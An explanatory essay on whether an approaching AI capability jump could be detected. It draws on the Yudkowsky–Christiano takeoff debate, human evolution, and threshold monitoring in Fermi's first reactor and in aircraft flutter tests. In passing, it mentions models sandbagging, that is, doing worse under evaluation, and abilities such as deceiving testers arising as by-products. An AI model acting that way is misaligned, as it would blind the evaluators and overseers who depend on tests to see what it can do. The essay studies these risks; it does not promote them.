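# How visible are intermediate AI systems, and could an approaching capability jump be detected?

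## What has to be judged: intermediate systems, observers and warning time

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances through a long series of systems, most of them somewhat more capable than the ones before. Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about later systems from earlier ones. This matters because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon, require precautions that take months or years to set up. There may be time to prepare if every dangerous system has a weaker forerunner that somebody has examined. But if a large gain in ability can come without a recognisable forerunner, people may learn of it only once it exists.

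Much of the worry comes from human evolution. Only about seven million years of intermediate steps separate humans from chimpanzees, compared with some 500 million years of animal evolution, yet only humans have mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. Eliezer Yudkowsky infers that AI might leap in the same way, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his debate with fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

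His opponent, Paul Christiano (2018), argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make than the invention itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. Engineers also test their prototypes, whereas nobody examined early humans to find out what their descendants would do. This reply is reasonable, but Yudkowsky objects that the worse version could come five days earlier rather than five years. Even five years would give no warning unless somebody examined the earlier version and recognised what it pointed to.

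### Four terms

An *intermediate system* is any system on the way to a much more capable one. *Homo erectus*, an early human species that probably had language but no mathematics, was an intermediate system on the way to modern humans. This year's AI models may also be intermediate systems.

An *observer* is anyone who can examine intermediate systems and act on what they find. A government institute is an observer if it tests a model before release and can press the developer to delay. The developer, outside evaluators and the public are also observers, though they see very different things.

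A *capability jump* is a gain in ability much larger than the earlier trend on a stated measure would have predicted. This definition follows *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology; the group had verified around five of them.

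Someone has to choose the stated measure and decide how to extend the trend, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement for this. The method also fails for anything that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which the method counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such trivial cases. That is not always possible for AI, because some abilities, which researchers call *emergent abilities*, are near zero in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones.

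*Warning time* is the time between the first signs of an ability and the ability itself, minus the time taken by testing and reporting. It is shorter still if tests understate what the system can do. If the signs appear ten months before the ability, and testing and reporting take four months, an observer has at most six months to respond.

### How developers make a large language model

Most of the AI systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them in stages. Three of these stages change what the finished system can do, and each produces intermediate systems that an observer could test.

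During *pre-training*, the model processes an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts which fragment comes next. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the model gave the true next fragment a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, using the natural logarithm. The average error over a body of text is the *loss*, and *e* raised to the power of the loss is the *perplexity*. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely fragments. Intermediate systems include the copies of the model that developers can save at intervals during the run and the smaller models they can train beforehand by the same recipe.

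The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Developers refine it in *post-training*, partly by training it on good examples and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards the better attempts. A computer can check the answers to mathematics and programming tasks, so reinforcement learning on them needs little human labour. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so this stage too yields a string of versions.

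An observer who watched only pre-training loss would have rated OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 as equals, missing the capability o1 gained after pre-training. Both models have a pre-training loss of about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But on an internal index of general capability at Anthropic, a rival developer, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

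Finally, developers turn the model into a working system. They write its standing instructions, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and add *scaffolding*, software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They may also let it use more computing power on each answer. These changes can affect what the system can do without altering the model's weights, and a user may add a tool long after the developer's tests have ended. A model can therefore have a *latent capability*, something it can do with some prompt, tool set-up or light further training but does not show in ordinary use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover a system's unexpected capabilities only after it is deployed. In such a case, the observer already had access to the intermediate system but misjudged what it could do.

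### Continuity and detectability

Whether progress will be smooth is a separate question from whether anyone will see it coming, although a smooth trend is the easiest to extend. Continuity is a property of the progress curve, while *detectability* depends on what an observer could tell in advance by examining the intermediate systems, so progress can have either one without the other.

AI capability could grow along a smooth curve without warning anyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the regular curve becomes visible only when someone later finds the right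 measure, too late for it to serve as a warning.

A capability jump can also be foreseen, but only with evidence from elsewhere, because a jump by definition departs from the earlier trend on its own measure. Observers can sometimes calculate from theory where a threshold lies, as the builders of the first nuclear reactor did. Sometimes a different measurement changes first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a case of this in small transformers (the network design behind today's language models). A known internal change preceded a particular ability, and the researchers used it to forecast when the ability would appear, about 15% of the training run in advance. They do not claim that the method works on the largest models.

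GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, may have both continued an existing trend and brought unexpected abilities. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on a standard collection of text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that GPT-3 also showed abilities that nobody had predicted, on tasks that perplexity does not measure.

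| Case | Example | Why there was or was not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and foreseen | GPT-3's error in predicting standard text | Anyone could extend the earlier trend |
| Smooth but unnoticed | The imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year | Researchers had only a vague measure |
| Abrupt but foreseen | A particular ability in small transformers | A known internal change came first |
| Abrupt and unforeseen | GPT-3's abilities on tasks outside that error measure | Nobody knew at what level of error they would appear |

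One model fills two rows, which is a reason to be wary of any claim that AI progress is or isn't smooth unless the claim includes a measure. For someone preparing for a dangerous ability, the most relevant measure is the one closest to that ability. A regular curve in another measure is reassuring only if there is a known relation between that measure and the ability.

### What an observer needs

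To be warned of a capability jump, an observer needs access to the intermediate systems, a measure that tracks the relevant ability, a way to extrapolate that measure, and enough time to act.

Developers have much more access to intermediate systems than outsiders do. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent researchers cannot build their own to study. The leading companies also use more capable systems internally than any they sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. An outsider who tests the newest public model is therefore studying an intermediate system that its developer has already surpassed. Insiders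 see more but can still be surprised; Mills writes that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers.

They had access, but they may have lacked a good way to measure capability. Tests can overstate or understate what an AI model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score, and that in experiments some models have done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. Underestimates are more troubling for an observer who wants a warning, because a model that fails at a dangerous task may still succeed on another attempt or with a different prompt or tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

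Loss can mislead observers who compare developers, even though it is a precise measure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120. One developer's software cuts the passage into 120 fragments and the other's cuts it into 150. The first model's loss, or average error per fragment, is then 1.0 and the second's is 0.8, although neither is the better predictor. In practice, Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief reports, so an outsider cannot compare the two scales.

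Extrapolation is also hard to act on, because it can predict roughly where on a curve new abilities will appear without predicting what they will be. A recent proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is an example. The Rupture Brief puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and at about 0.76 when the company's models began to resolve open mathematical problems. Pachocki extends the curve and expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he adds that he does not know what those abilities will be, and that "we may not be testing for them today". His forecast could justify more caution and more testing in general, but a hospital or an electricity company could not use it to decide what to defend against.

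In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argues that people could predict sudden abilities from the smooth trends if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets and noted when each ability appeared. They have only one case to observe, and it is still in progress. Christiano finds this too pessimistic. He is willing to forecast benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it, and he asks anyone who thinks these are the wrong measures to propose better ones. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show how revenue, for example, relates to the ability to design a weapon. Whether such a relation exists has to be determined separately for each ability.

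How much warning an observer needs depends on what the observer would do with it. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. A developer can move much faster. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models that September, according to The Rupture Brief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a gradual response to job losses assumes the disruption unfolds over years, and that if it might come suddenly, governments have to build the means of responding beforehand. The same is true of other dangers. Six months of warning may be ample for a government that already has the legal power to halt a release and the staff to judge when it should, but nearly useless to one that would first have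 to draft the law.

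## What an observer of human evolution could have predicted

Human evolution had no observer, but if a competent one could have foreseen mathematics and spaceships by studying early humans, people who examine AI models can reasonably hope for some warning of a capability jump.

### Selection without foresight

In natural selection, inherited traits spread when the animals that carry them leave more offspring. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) compared this process to a tinkerer who makes a radio cabinet out of a broken chair because the chair happens to be there. He thought this was a better comparison than engineering, which many writers have used, because an engineer knows what the product will be before starting and works with materials and machines prepared for the job.

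Jacob gives the lung as an example. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen and began swallowing air, absorbing oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger gullet surface absorbed more oxygen and had an advantage. Pouches formed in the gullet and, over many generations, grew into lungs. Each stage helped fish breathe in stagnant water, and the organ's later use on land played no part in its evolution. An observer at the pool would have seen only a fish with an enlarged gullet.

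So a design is never tested for uses it does not yet have. The tests also go unrecorded. A variant that fails disappears, along with whatever made it fail, and the fossils that remain were preserved by chance in mud and volcanic ash. An aircraft company, by contrast, can keep the drawings and test results of the prototypes it scraps.

An observer would also have had trouble knowing what to test. Jacob calls the brain the main adaptation of our species, but adds that what it is adapted to "is not clear at all". Examining what animals are made of would not have helped much. According to Jacob, all vertebrates consist of much the same substances and differ mainly in when, where and in what amounts the body makes them, so a small change in timing can greatly alter how an animal behaves. He concludes that we can explain a system's properties from its components but cannot deduce them in advance.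 This is too strong as a universal rule, since physicists derive the behaviour of gases from that of molecules, but nobody has yet done the same for brains and their components.

Both sides of the AI debate agree on all of this. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky himself contrasts the blindness of natural selection with intelligent foresight, which can test a plan by reasoning instead of trying everything in reality. The two sides disagree about what changes when people with foresight build the intermediate systems.

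### Four visits to the human lineage

Suppose an observer with modern instruments and unlimited time examines our ancestors at four dates. The figures are approximate, and new discoveries keep changing some of them.

| Years ago | What the observer finds | Brain volume | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | *Australopithecus afarensis*, an ape that walks upright; evidence for stone tools this early is disputed | 450 cm³ | Simple stone flakes became common over the next million years |
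| 1.7 million | *Homo erectus*, with the first hand axes | 550–900 cm³ | Hand axes stayed in use for about 1.5 million years |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, with finer stone points | 1,300–1,400 cm³ | Nobody farmed for almost 290,000 years |
| 50,000 | *Homo sapiens* from Africa to Australia, with cave paintings in Indonesia | 1,400–1,500 cm³ | Farming, about 38,000 years later |

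On the earliest visit, an observer would have found little to report, only an ape with a brain slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, which is about 400 cm³. The hand axes of *Homo erectus* would have been more impressive. But an observer who then returned every hundred thousand years would have seen nearly the same tools on a dozen visits, and might reasonably have concluded that progress in tools had stopped.

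The people who lived at Jebel Irhoud had faces much like ours and brains as large. Members of their species landed on the Moon within 300,000 years, about 4% of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the species lived only by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of those 300,000 years. Farming began about 11,500 years ago and writing about 5,300 years ago.

### Which measure would have given a warning?

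Brain volume is the obvious measure to extrapolate. It tripled between 3.2 million and 300,000 years ago, doubling every 1.8 million years. Extending that trend to the present gives a further increase of about 12%, to roughly 1,500 cm³, but the average today is about 1,350 cm³. Even a correct forecast would have been useless, because nobody could have predicted agriculture, let alone nuclear weapons, from a 12% increase in brain volume.

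An observer relying on brain volume would also have raised false alarms. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, and Neanderthals, who died out around 40,000 years ago, had brains at least as large as ours. The same observer would have underestimated *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species on the Indonesian island of Flores that had a brain the size of a chimpanzee's but apparently made stone tools.

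How accurately the young copied skills from their elders might have been a better measure, though few observers would have thought to record it. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites work by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass from one learner to the next. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the chain lasts on average for 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, counting the one that fails. With 90% accuracy that is 10 attempts, and with 95% it is 20. An observer would have recorded an improvement of only five percentage points while the expected life of a skill doubled. Real skills vary in difficulty, which would blur the effect, but a modest change in one measure can still be a large change in another. To choose this measure, the observer would have had to know already that passing on skills was what mattered.

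### Was the ability already there?

If the people of Jebel Irhoud could have learned algebra, then humans had a latent capability that nobody drew out during the long delay. The evidence for this is good for part of the delay. Children everywhere can learn to read and do algebra if someone teaches them, including the children of peoples whose ancestors separated some 50,000 years ago. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and writing at least twice, in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestors of all these peoples already had the necessary brains.

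The evidence from earlier periods is less clear. The braincases from Jebel Irhoud are longer and lower than ours, and the rounded modern shape became established only between roughly 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. No one can tell from a skull whether this change affected how people thought, so part of the delay may have been biological.

An observer could in principle have settled the matter by sending a child of 100,000 years ago to school, but there were no schools then, and no writing or algebra to teach. The observer would have had to supply these, which would have required knowing what was coming. Someone who tested the child on what her own society offered might have found that she was good at tracking animals. Testing AI models is easier because testers can give a model any tool that exists, but they can't give it one that nobody has invented.

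### Two imaginary observers

"Surprised by Brains", a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), imagines two observers who have watched the whole universe but have never seen an intelligence. They argue about some new creatures with language. The Believer expects these creatures to design complex machines within centuries, about a thousand times faster than evolution could. The Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like this, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. When the Believer says that chimpanzees will not keep up, the Skeptic objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the hominids and should therefore do 95% as well.

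The Believer is comically overcautious as well. The Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. When pressed to say why chimpanzees would fall behind, the Believer offers several guesses, including a feedback loop and a critical threshold in the nature of thought, and admits that the causes are hard to untangle.

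This is an effective argument against the Skeptic. Anyone who had extrapolated from past rates, or assumed that similar genes meant similar abilities, would have been badly wrong about humans. But Yudkowsky wrote both characters knowing how human evolution turned out. The Believer's evidence is that brains have been growing and that something equally unprecedented happened once before, when the first self-copying molecule appeared. An observer could not have used either fact to date the change or to distinguish humans from Neanderthals. The Believer expects the matter to become undeniable in ten or twenty million years, a forecast that even a very conscientious government could do little with.

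Hanson replied that chimpanzees could not acquire a useful innovation in the human brain, whereas people copy one another's inventions, and this copying limits how far ahead the first inventor can get. His point is more about who would gain from a capability jump than about whether anyone would see it coming, though copying also gives outsiders more systems to examine.

Two essays later in the book, Yudkowsky suggests why the leap would have been so hard to predict. He guesses that modelling other individuals led to better models of oneself, which made language possible, which led to politics and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals. Each improvement put another within reach, in what he calls a cascade, without natural selection speeding up. If he is right, an observer who measured the strength of selection would have found nothing unusual. He concedes that the fossil record hardly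 shows what happened in what order or why, that predicting which changes will cascade seems very difficult, and that the sample size is one.

### Was intelligence ever the target?

Christiano explains the human leap differently, in passages of *Takeoff speeds* that Ngo quotes. Chimpanzees do not live by designing technology or doing science, so selection mostly did not favour the abilities these require. Selection also acted on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for a very long time, and once selection began to favour such abilities, they could improve quickly. In general, he argues, evolution produces continuous change on the narrow measure it optimises but can produce extremely fast change on others. AI developers optimise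 for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to grow much more steadily.

This is encouraging for an observer, because a developer's customers and testers measure roughly what the developer is trying to improve. But Christiano also says that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. A developer who wants a useful assistant is not trying to make a model that can deceive its testers or help a novice culture a virus. If those abilities come as by-products, as science did for the apes, his argument gives no reason to expect them to arrive smoothly.

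Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in a September 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepts that selection was not aiming at general ability, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when designers do aim at it. But he argues that a small design change can bring a very large gain in ability. Relatively few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, yet brains that selection had shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of designing a nuclear plant. He accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance by moving from "evolution was different" to "AI may go differently" and then to "AI will go smoothly".

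The existence of such a change is hard to deny, but that doesn't settle whether AI developers would come upon a weak version first and recognise it. Yudkowsky answers that *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human and did come first, and he asks where the chimpanzees are whose spaceships get 10% of the way to the Moon. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks 95% of the design must bring a fair share of the results. But because nobody ever tested *Homo erectus*, it is a weaker reply to someone who only hopes to notice the 95% and test it.

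Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone could measure such progress. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a given task requires as techniques improve, or how good the results are when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the computing-power measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. He asked what the vertical axis of a graph of real AI progress would be, and when in hominid history intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano held that cultural change overtook biological evolution at the point when the two were equally fast. If so, someone tracking both rates would have seen them converge, but he did not say what unit to measure them in.

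Ngo doubts that AI designers are as different from natural selection as Christiano's argument requires. By his own rough estimate, there is a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. As an example of people failing to do so, he cites the neglect of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

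He adds that AI researchers leave most of the detailed design to a training algorithm and do not understand those details well, so they may miss an important idea. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want, and so train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over. And if computing power multiplies the value of a good idea, an overlooked idea produces a bigger jump the later someone finds it. AI Impacts documented that large jumps are rare in other technologies, which is evidence against this argument. Ngo replies that the fairer comparison is with fields that depend directly on a resource that keeps getting exponentially cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

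He asks whether we would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing any example of it, and he suspects not. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

### Is evolution evidence at all?

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, would drop evolution from the discussion altogether. In most species, animals pass on their genes but not what they learn. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while genes change by a single step. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than genes can change. On this account, individual brains improved gradually, and progress became much faster once people could pass on much of what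 they had learned.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than millions of small ones whose results they delete. Pope argues that AI therefore lacks the mechanism behind the human leap, and that the leap is no evidence about AI, even as an illustration. He allows that AI progress could still accelerate sharply, for instance when AIs do AI research, but any reason to expect that would have to come from AI itself.

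The figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to compare an adjustment in a brain with a change in a population's genes. The conclusion also depends on Pope's explanation of the human leap being right, and Yudkowsky would give more weight to the design of the brain. If Pope is right, an observer of early humans could have used more than brain volume to make predictions. Someone who knew how much each generation learned, and that nearly all of it was lost at death, could have predicted an enormous change if those losses ever fell. They couldn't have predicted when this would happen, but they would have known to watch for a fall in the losses.

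### Nobody looking, or nothing to see

People who cite human evolution as a warning about AI often confuse the claim that nobody was watching with the claim that an observer would have seen no sign of what was coming.

Nobody was observing human evolution as it happened. This has little bearing on AI, because developers and outside evaluators do examine intermediate systems, even if outsiders see only some of them. If the lack of an observer were the only reason human intelligence emerged without warning, the remedy for AI would be wider access and better tests.

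There were visible signs of change in human evolution, so this history does not show that better tests would be useless. Brains tripled in volume and tools improved, and by the time of Jebel Irhoud an attentive observer should have thought this lineage unusual. But the observer had no earlier intelligent species to compare it with, and brain growth, the most visible trend, levelled off long before farming, writing or science appeared. The observer could fairly have reported that these animals were worth watching, but not what they would do or when.

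AI observers have an important advantage in that they can experiment. Ngo imagines putting chimpanzees through a few thousand years of strong artificial selection to find out whether they would acquire useful cultural skills. A developer can do something comparable in weeks by training small models on different data and comparing the results. AI observers also have humans as an example of what general intelligence can do, although Ngo notes that this has not brought much progress in understanding how it works. But experiments help most with abilities that somebody has thought to test, and for others a developer may not be much better off than the visitor to Jebel Irhoud.

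### A history told by the survivors

The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks wide partly because everything in between is extinct. About 100,000 years ago, Neanderthals, Denisovans (a related group in Asia) and *Homo floresiensis* lived at the same time as our ancestors. If they were still alive, researchers could test them, and might find that some had a good part of human ability but had achieved little with it. Researchers could then examine Yudkowsky's claim that evolution's path did not pass through creatures with nearly human generality and a tenth of the impact. Most of the surviving evidence about these groups is stone tools and bones.

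Much of what early humans made has rotted away. In 2023 archaeologists reported two interlocking logs from Kalambo Falls in Zambia that someone had shaped with tools at least 476,000 years ago, before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. The wood survived because the ground was waterlogged. Some apparent leaps in the archaeological record may only mark when people began making things that last.

We also use hindsight to decide which systems count as intermediate. We call *Homo erectus* intermediate because we know what came afterwards. Yudkowsky expects that, whatever happens with AI, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. Finding them in hindsight would not show that anyone could have identified them beforehand.

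We can't infer from human evolution how common leaps in intelligence are, because anyone who asks how intelligence arose must belong to a lineage in which it did. We would find a successful leap in our past whether such leaps are common or almost never happen. Jacob makes a similar point about life, which may have appeared on Earth only once and whose probability nobody can estimate. Human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring a very large gain in ability, which is the core of Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano, but it doesn't show that such gains are likely or that they usually come without warning.

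Human evolution also can't show how reliable any warning sign would have been, because we don't know how often the sign appeared and nothing followed. Jacob cites an estimate of around 500 million extinct species, compared with a few million living ones, and nobody knows how many of the extinct species evolved larger brains over a million years before dying out. AI developers can judge the reliability of warning signs better if they keep the results of disappointing models as well as those of the models they released.

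## When prototype tests warn of a threshold

Engineers who expect a machine to become dangerous past some threshold usually approach that threshold in steps. They predict how the next version will behave, build it with instruments attached, test it and compare the result with the prediction. If the two agree, they may take a larger step next time. If not, they stop until they understand why. Evolution, by contrast, involved no predictions that could be checked, and most of its failures left no trace.

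Whether a prototype behaves as its builders predicted matters more than whether it works, because a correct prediction supports the theory they will use for the next version, while success alone shows only that this version works. They need that theory most near a *threshold*, where a small change in a design causes a large change in what it does, so the last version's performance is a poor guide to the next one's.

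### Counting neutrons in Chicago

In November 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team began building the first nuclear reactor, which they called a pile, by stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split further uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. In a small pile too many neutrons escape, so *k* is below 1 and the reaction dies out. Adding layers keeps a larger share of the neutrons inside, which raises *k*. When *k* reaches 1, the pile is *critical* and the reaction sustains itself. Above 1, the reaction grows.

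A pile below the threshold still gives its builders something to measure, because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, a training handbook, follows 100 neutrons through a reactor with a *k* of 0.6. They produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then about 22. If a fresh supply of *S* neutrons arrives in every generation, the total at any moment consists of the new arrivals plus the surviving descendants of all the earlier ones:

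*N* = *S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = *S*/(1 − *k*)

So the pile multiplies its source neutrons by 1/(1 − *k*). A *k* of 0.9 multiplies them by 10, 0.99 by 100 and 0.999 by 1,000. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, points out that halving the remaining distance to the threshold doubles the count.

The count approaches infinity at the threshold. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US government account of the wartime bomb project, says that such an approach is hard to observe. But the inverse of the count, 1/*N* = (1 − *k*)/*S*, falls to zero in a straight line as *k* rises to 1. Engineers therefore plot the inverse count against whatever they are changing, such as the number of layers, and extend the line to zero.

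The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* gives an example in which an operator pulls a neutron-absorbing rod out of a reactor two inches at a time. The count rises from 50 per second with the rod fully in to 500 at 12 inches. The inverse of the count falls to a tenth of its starting value, and a line through the inverse values reaches zero at about 13 inches, which is the estimated threshold. The first two readings alone would have put the threshold at 22 inches, overestimating the remaining room by about nine inches, but every later pair gives about 13.

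### How good was Fermi's prediction?

Fermi's team had already built thirty experimental piles that were too small to go critical, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The team used them to estimate what *k* would be in an infinitely large pile of the same materials, and from those estimates calculated how big the real pile had to be.

Once the new pile reached its 15th layer, the builders also took a neutron count at the end of every shift. Each night they left indium foil near the centre and measured how radioactive it had become by morning. To allow for the pile's growing size, Fermi divided the square of its effective radius by the foil's count, which gave an adjusted inverse count. The figures below come from his report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), except for those in the last column, which come from extending a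 straight line through each reading and the one above it.

| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Adjusted inverse count | Critical layer implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – | – |

Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. Because the curve bends slightly, the straight-line estimates all placed the threshold a little early, which is the safe direction. They converged as the pile grew. The builders were adding three or four layers a day, so at layer 45 they had about three days' notice.

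The calculations from the smaller piles had been less accurate. The pile went critical at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate called for. Part of the gap was deliberate caution, but Fermi concluded that the earlier experiments had also underestimated the multiplication factor, *k*, by about 0.003 or 0.004. The finished pile's *k* was about 1.0006 with all the absorbers out, so the error was at least five times the margin by which the pile exceeded the threshold. A team that had trusted its small prototypes and stopped counting neutrons could have built a critical pile without knowing it.

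### Time to respond

Layer 57 went on during the night of 1 December. Herbert Anderson, who led the night shift, removed all but one of the pile's cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, and saw from the neutron count that removing the last one would make the pile critical. Anderson recalls in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that he was greatly tempted to pull it himself. But Fermi had foreseen this and made him promise to record the measurement, lock all the rods in place and go to bed.

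The next day Fermi had the last rod pulled out in stages. At each stage he predicted where the neutron count would level off, then waited to see if he was right. Late in the morning, with the pile still below the threshold, an automatic safety rod slammed in because someone had set its trigger too low. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the last rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes, up to about half a watt.

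The waiting was necessary because the count takes longer to settle as the pile gets closer to critical. With a *k* of 0.9, the count comes within 5% of its final level after about 28 generations of neutrons. With 0.99 it needs about 300, and with 0.999 about 3,000. Anyone who read the counter too early would have thought the pile was further from critical than it was, and the risk of this error grew as the pile approached the threshold.

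Above the threshold, what gave the team time was a fact about uranium. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when an atom splits, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay later, some of them after nearly a minute. Just above the threshold the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it has to wait for them. The IAEA gives an approximate formula for the time in which the power grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7:

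*T* ≈ (*β* − *ρ*)/(*λρ*)

Here *β* is the delayed fraction, 0.0065; *ρ* is (*k* − 1)/*k*; and *λ*, the average rate at which the fragments decay, is about 0.1 per second. For a *k* of 1.0006, *T* is about 98 seconds, so the power doubles every 68 seconds. Fermi reported a doubling about every minute. If every neutron had appeared instantly, the power would have doubled in roughly 0.1 to 1 second, depending on the design, which is too fast for anyone to work a rod by hand.

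This protection ends when *k* exceeds 1 by about the delayed fraction, because the reaction can then grow on the instant neutrons alone. Fermi's pile was less than a tenth of the way to that point. He could safely cross the threshold because he knew how far beyond it the danger began, and a single layer could not take the pile that far.

Engineers used the same method a year later on a larger reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with slightly less success. They loaded uranium in batches, counted, plotted the inverse of the count and checked whether the next batch would be safe. Newson, one of the two people plotting that night, recalls in *Graveyard shift* that the early readings meant little because the loaded part of the reactor had an irregular shape. Later the plot showed that the next batch would be too much, but nobody had told the loading crew to stop while the others counted and plotted.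 Newson hurried out to stop them, but they finished filling the hole they had started, and once they had removed the control rods the counter showed that the reactor was slightly past critical. The overshoot was harmless because each batch was small. It is a minor example of how a correct warning can lose its value if it doesn't reach the people who can act on it in time.

### Shaking an aircraft at a safe speed

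An aircraft's wings bend and twist slightly in flight. Above a certain airspeed, the airflow can feed energy into these movements faster than the structure loses it, and the vibration grows. This is called *flutter*, and it can destroy a wing within seconds, so a test pilot can't safely find that airspeed by flying faster until flutter begins.

Instead, the pilot shakes the aircraft at a safe speed, with a sharp movement of the controls or a vibrating device, while sensors record how fast the vibration dies away, which engineers call the damping. If each swing is 80% as large as the one before, the vibration soon disappears. At 100% it would continue for ever, and above 100% it would grow, so this percentage is much like *k* in a reactor. If it is 80% at 300 knots, 85% at 350 and 90% at 400, a straight line through these points reaches 100%, where flutter begins, at 500 knots. The engineers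 can then clear the pilot for a slightly higher speed and measure again.

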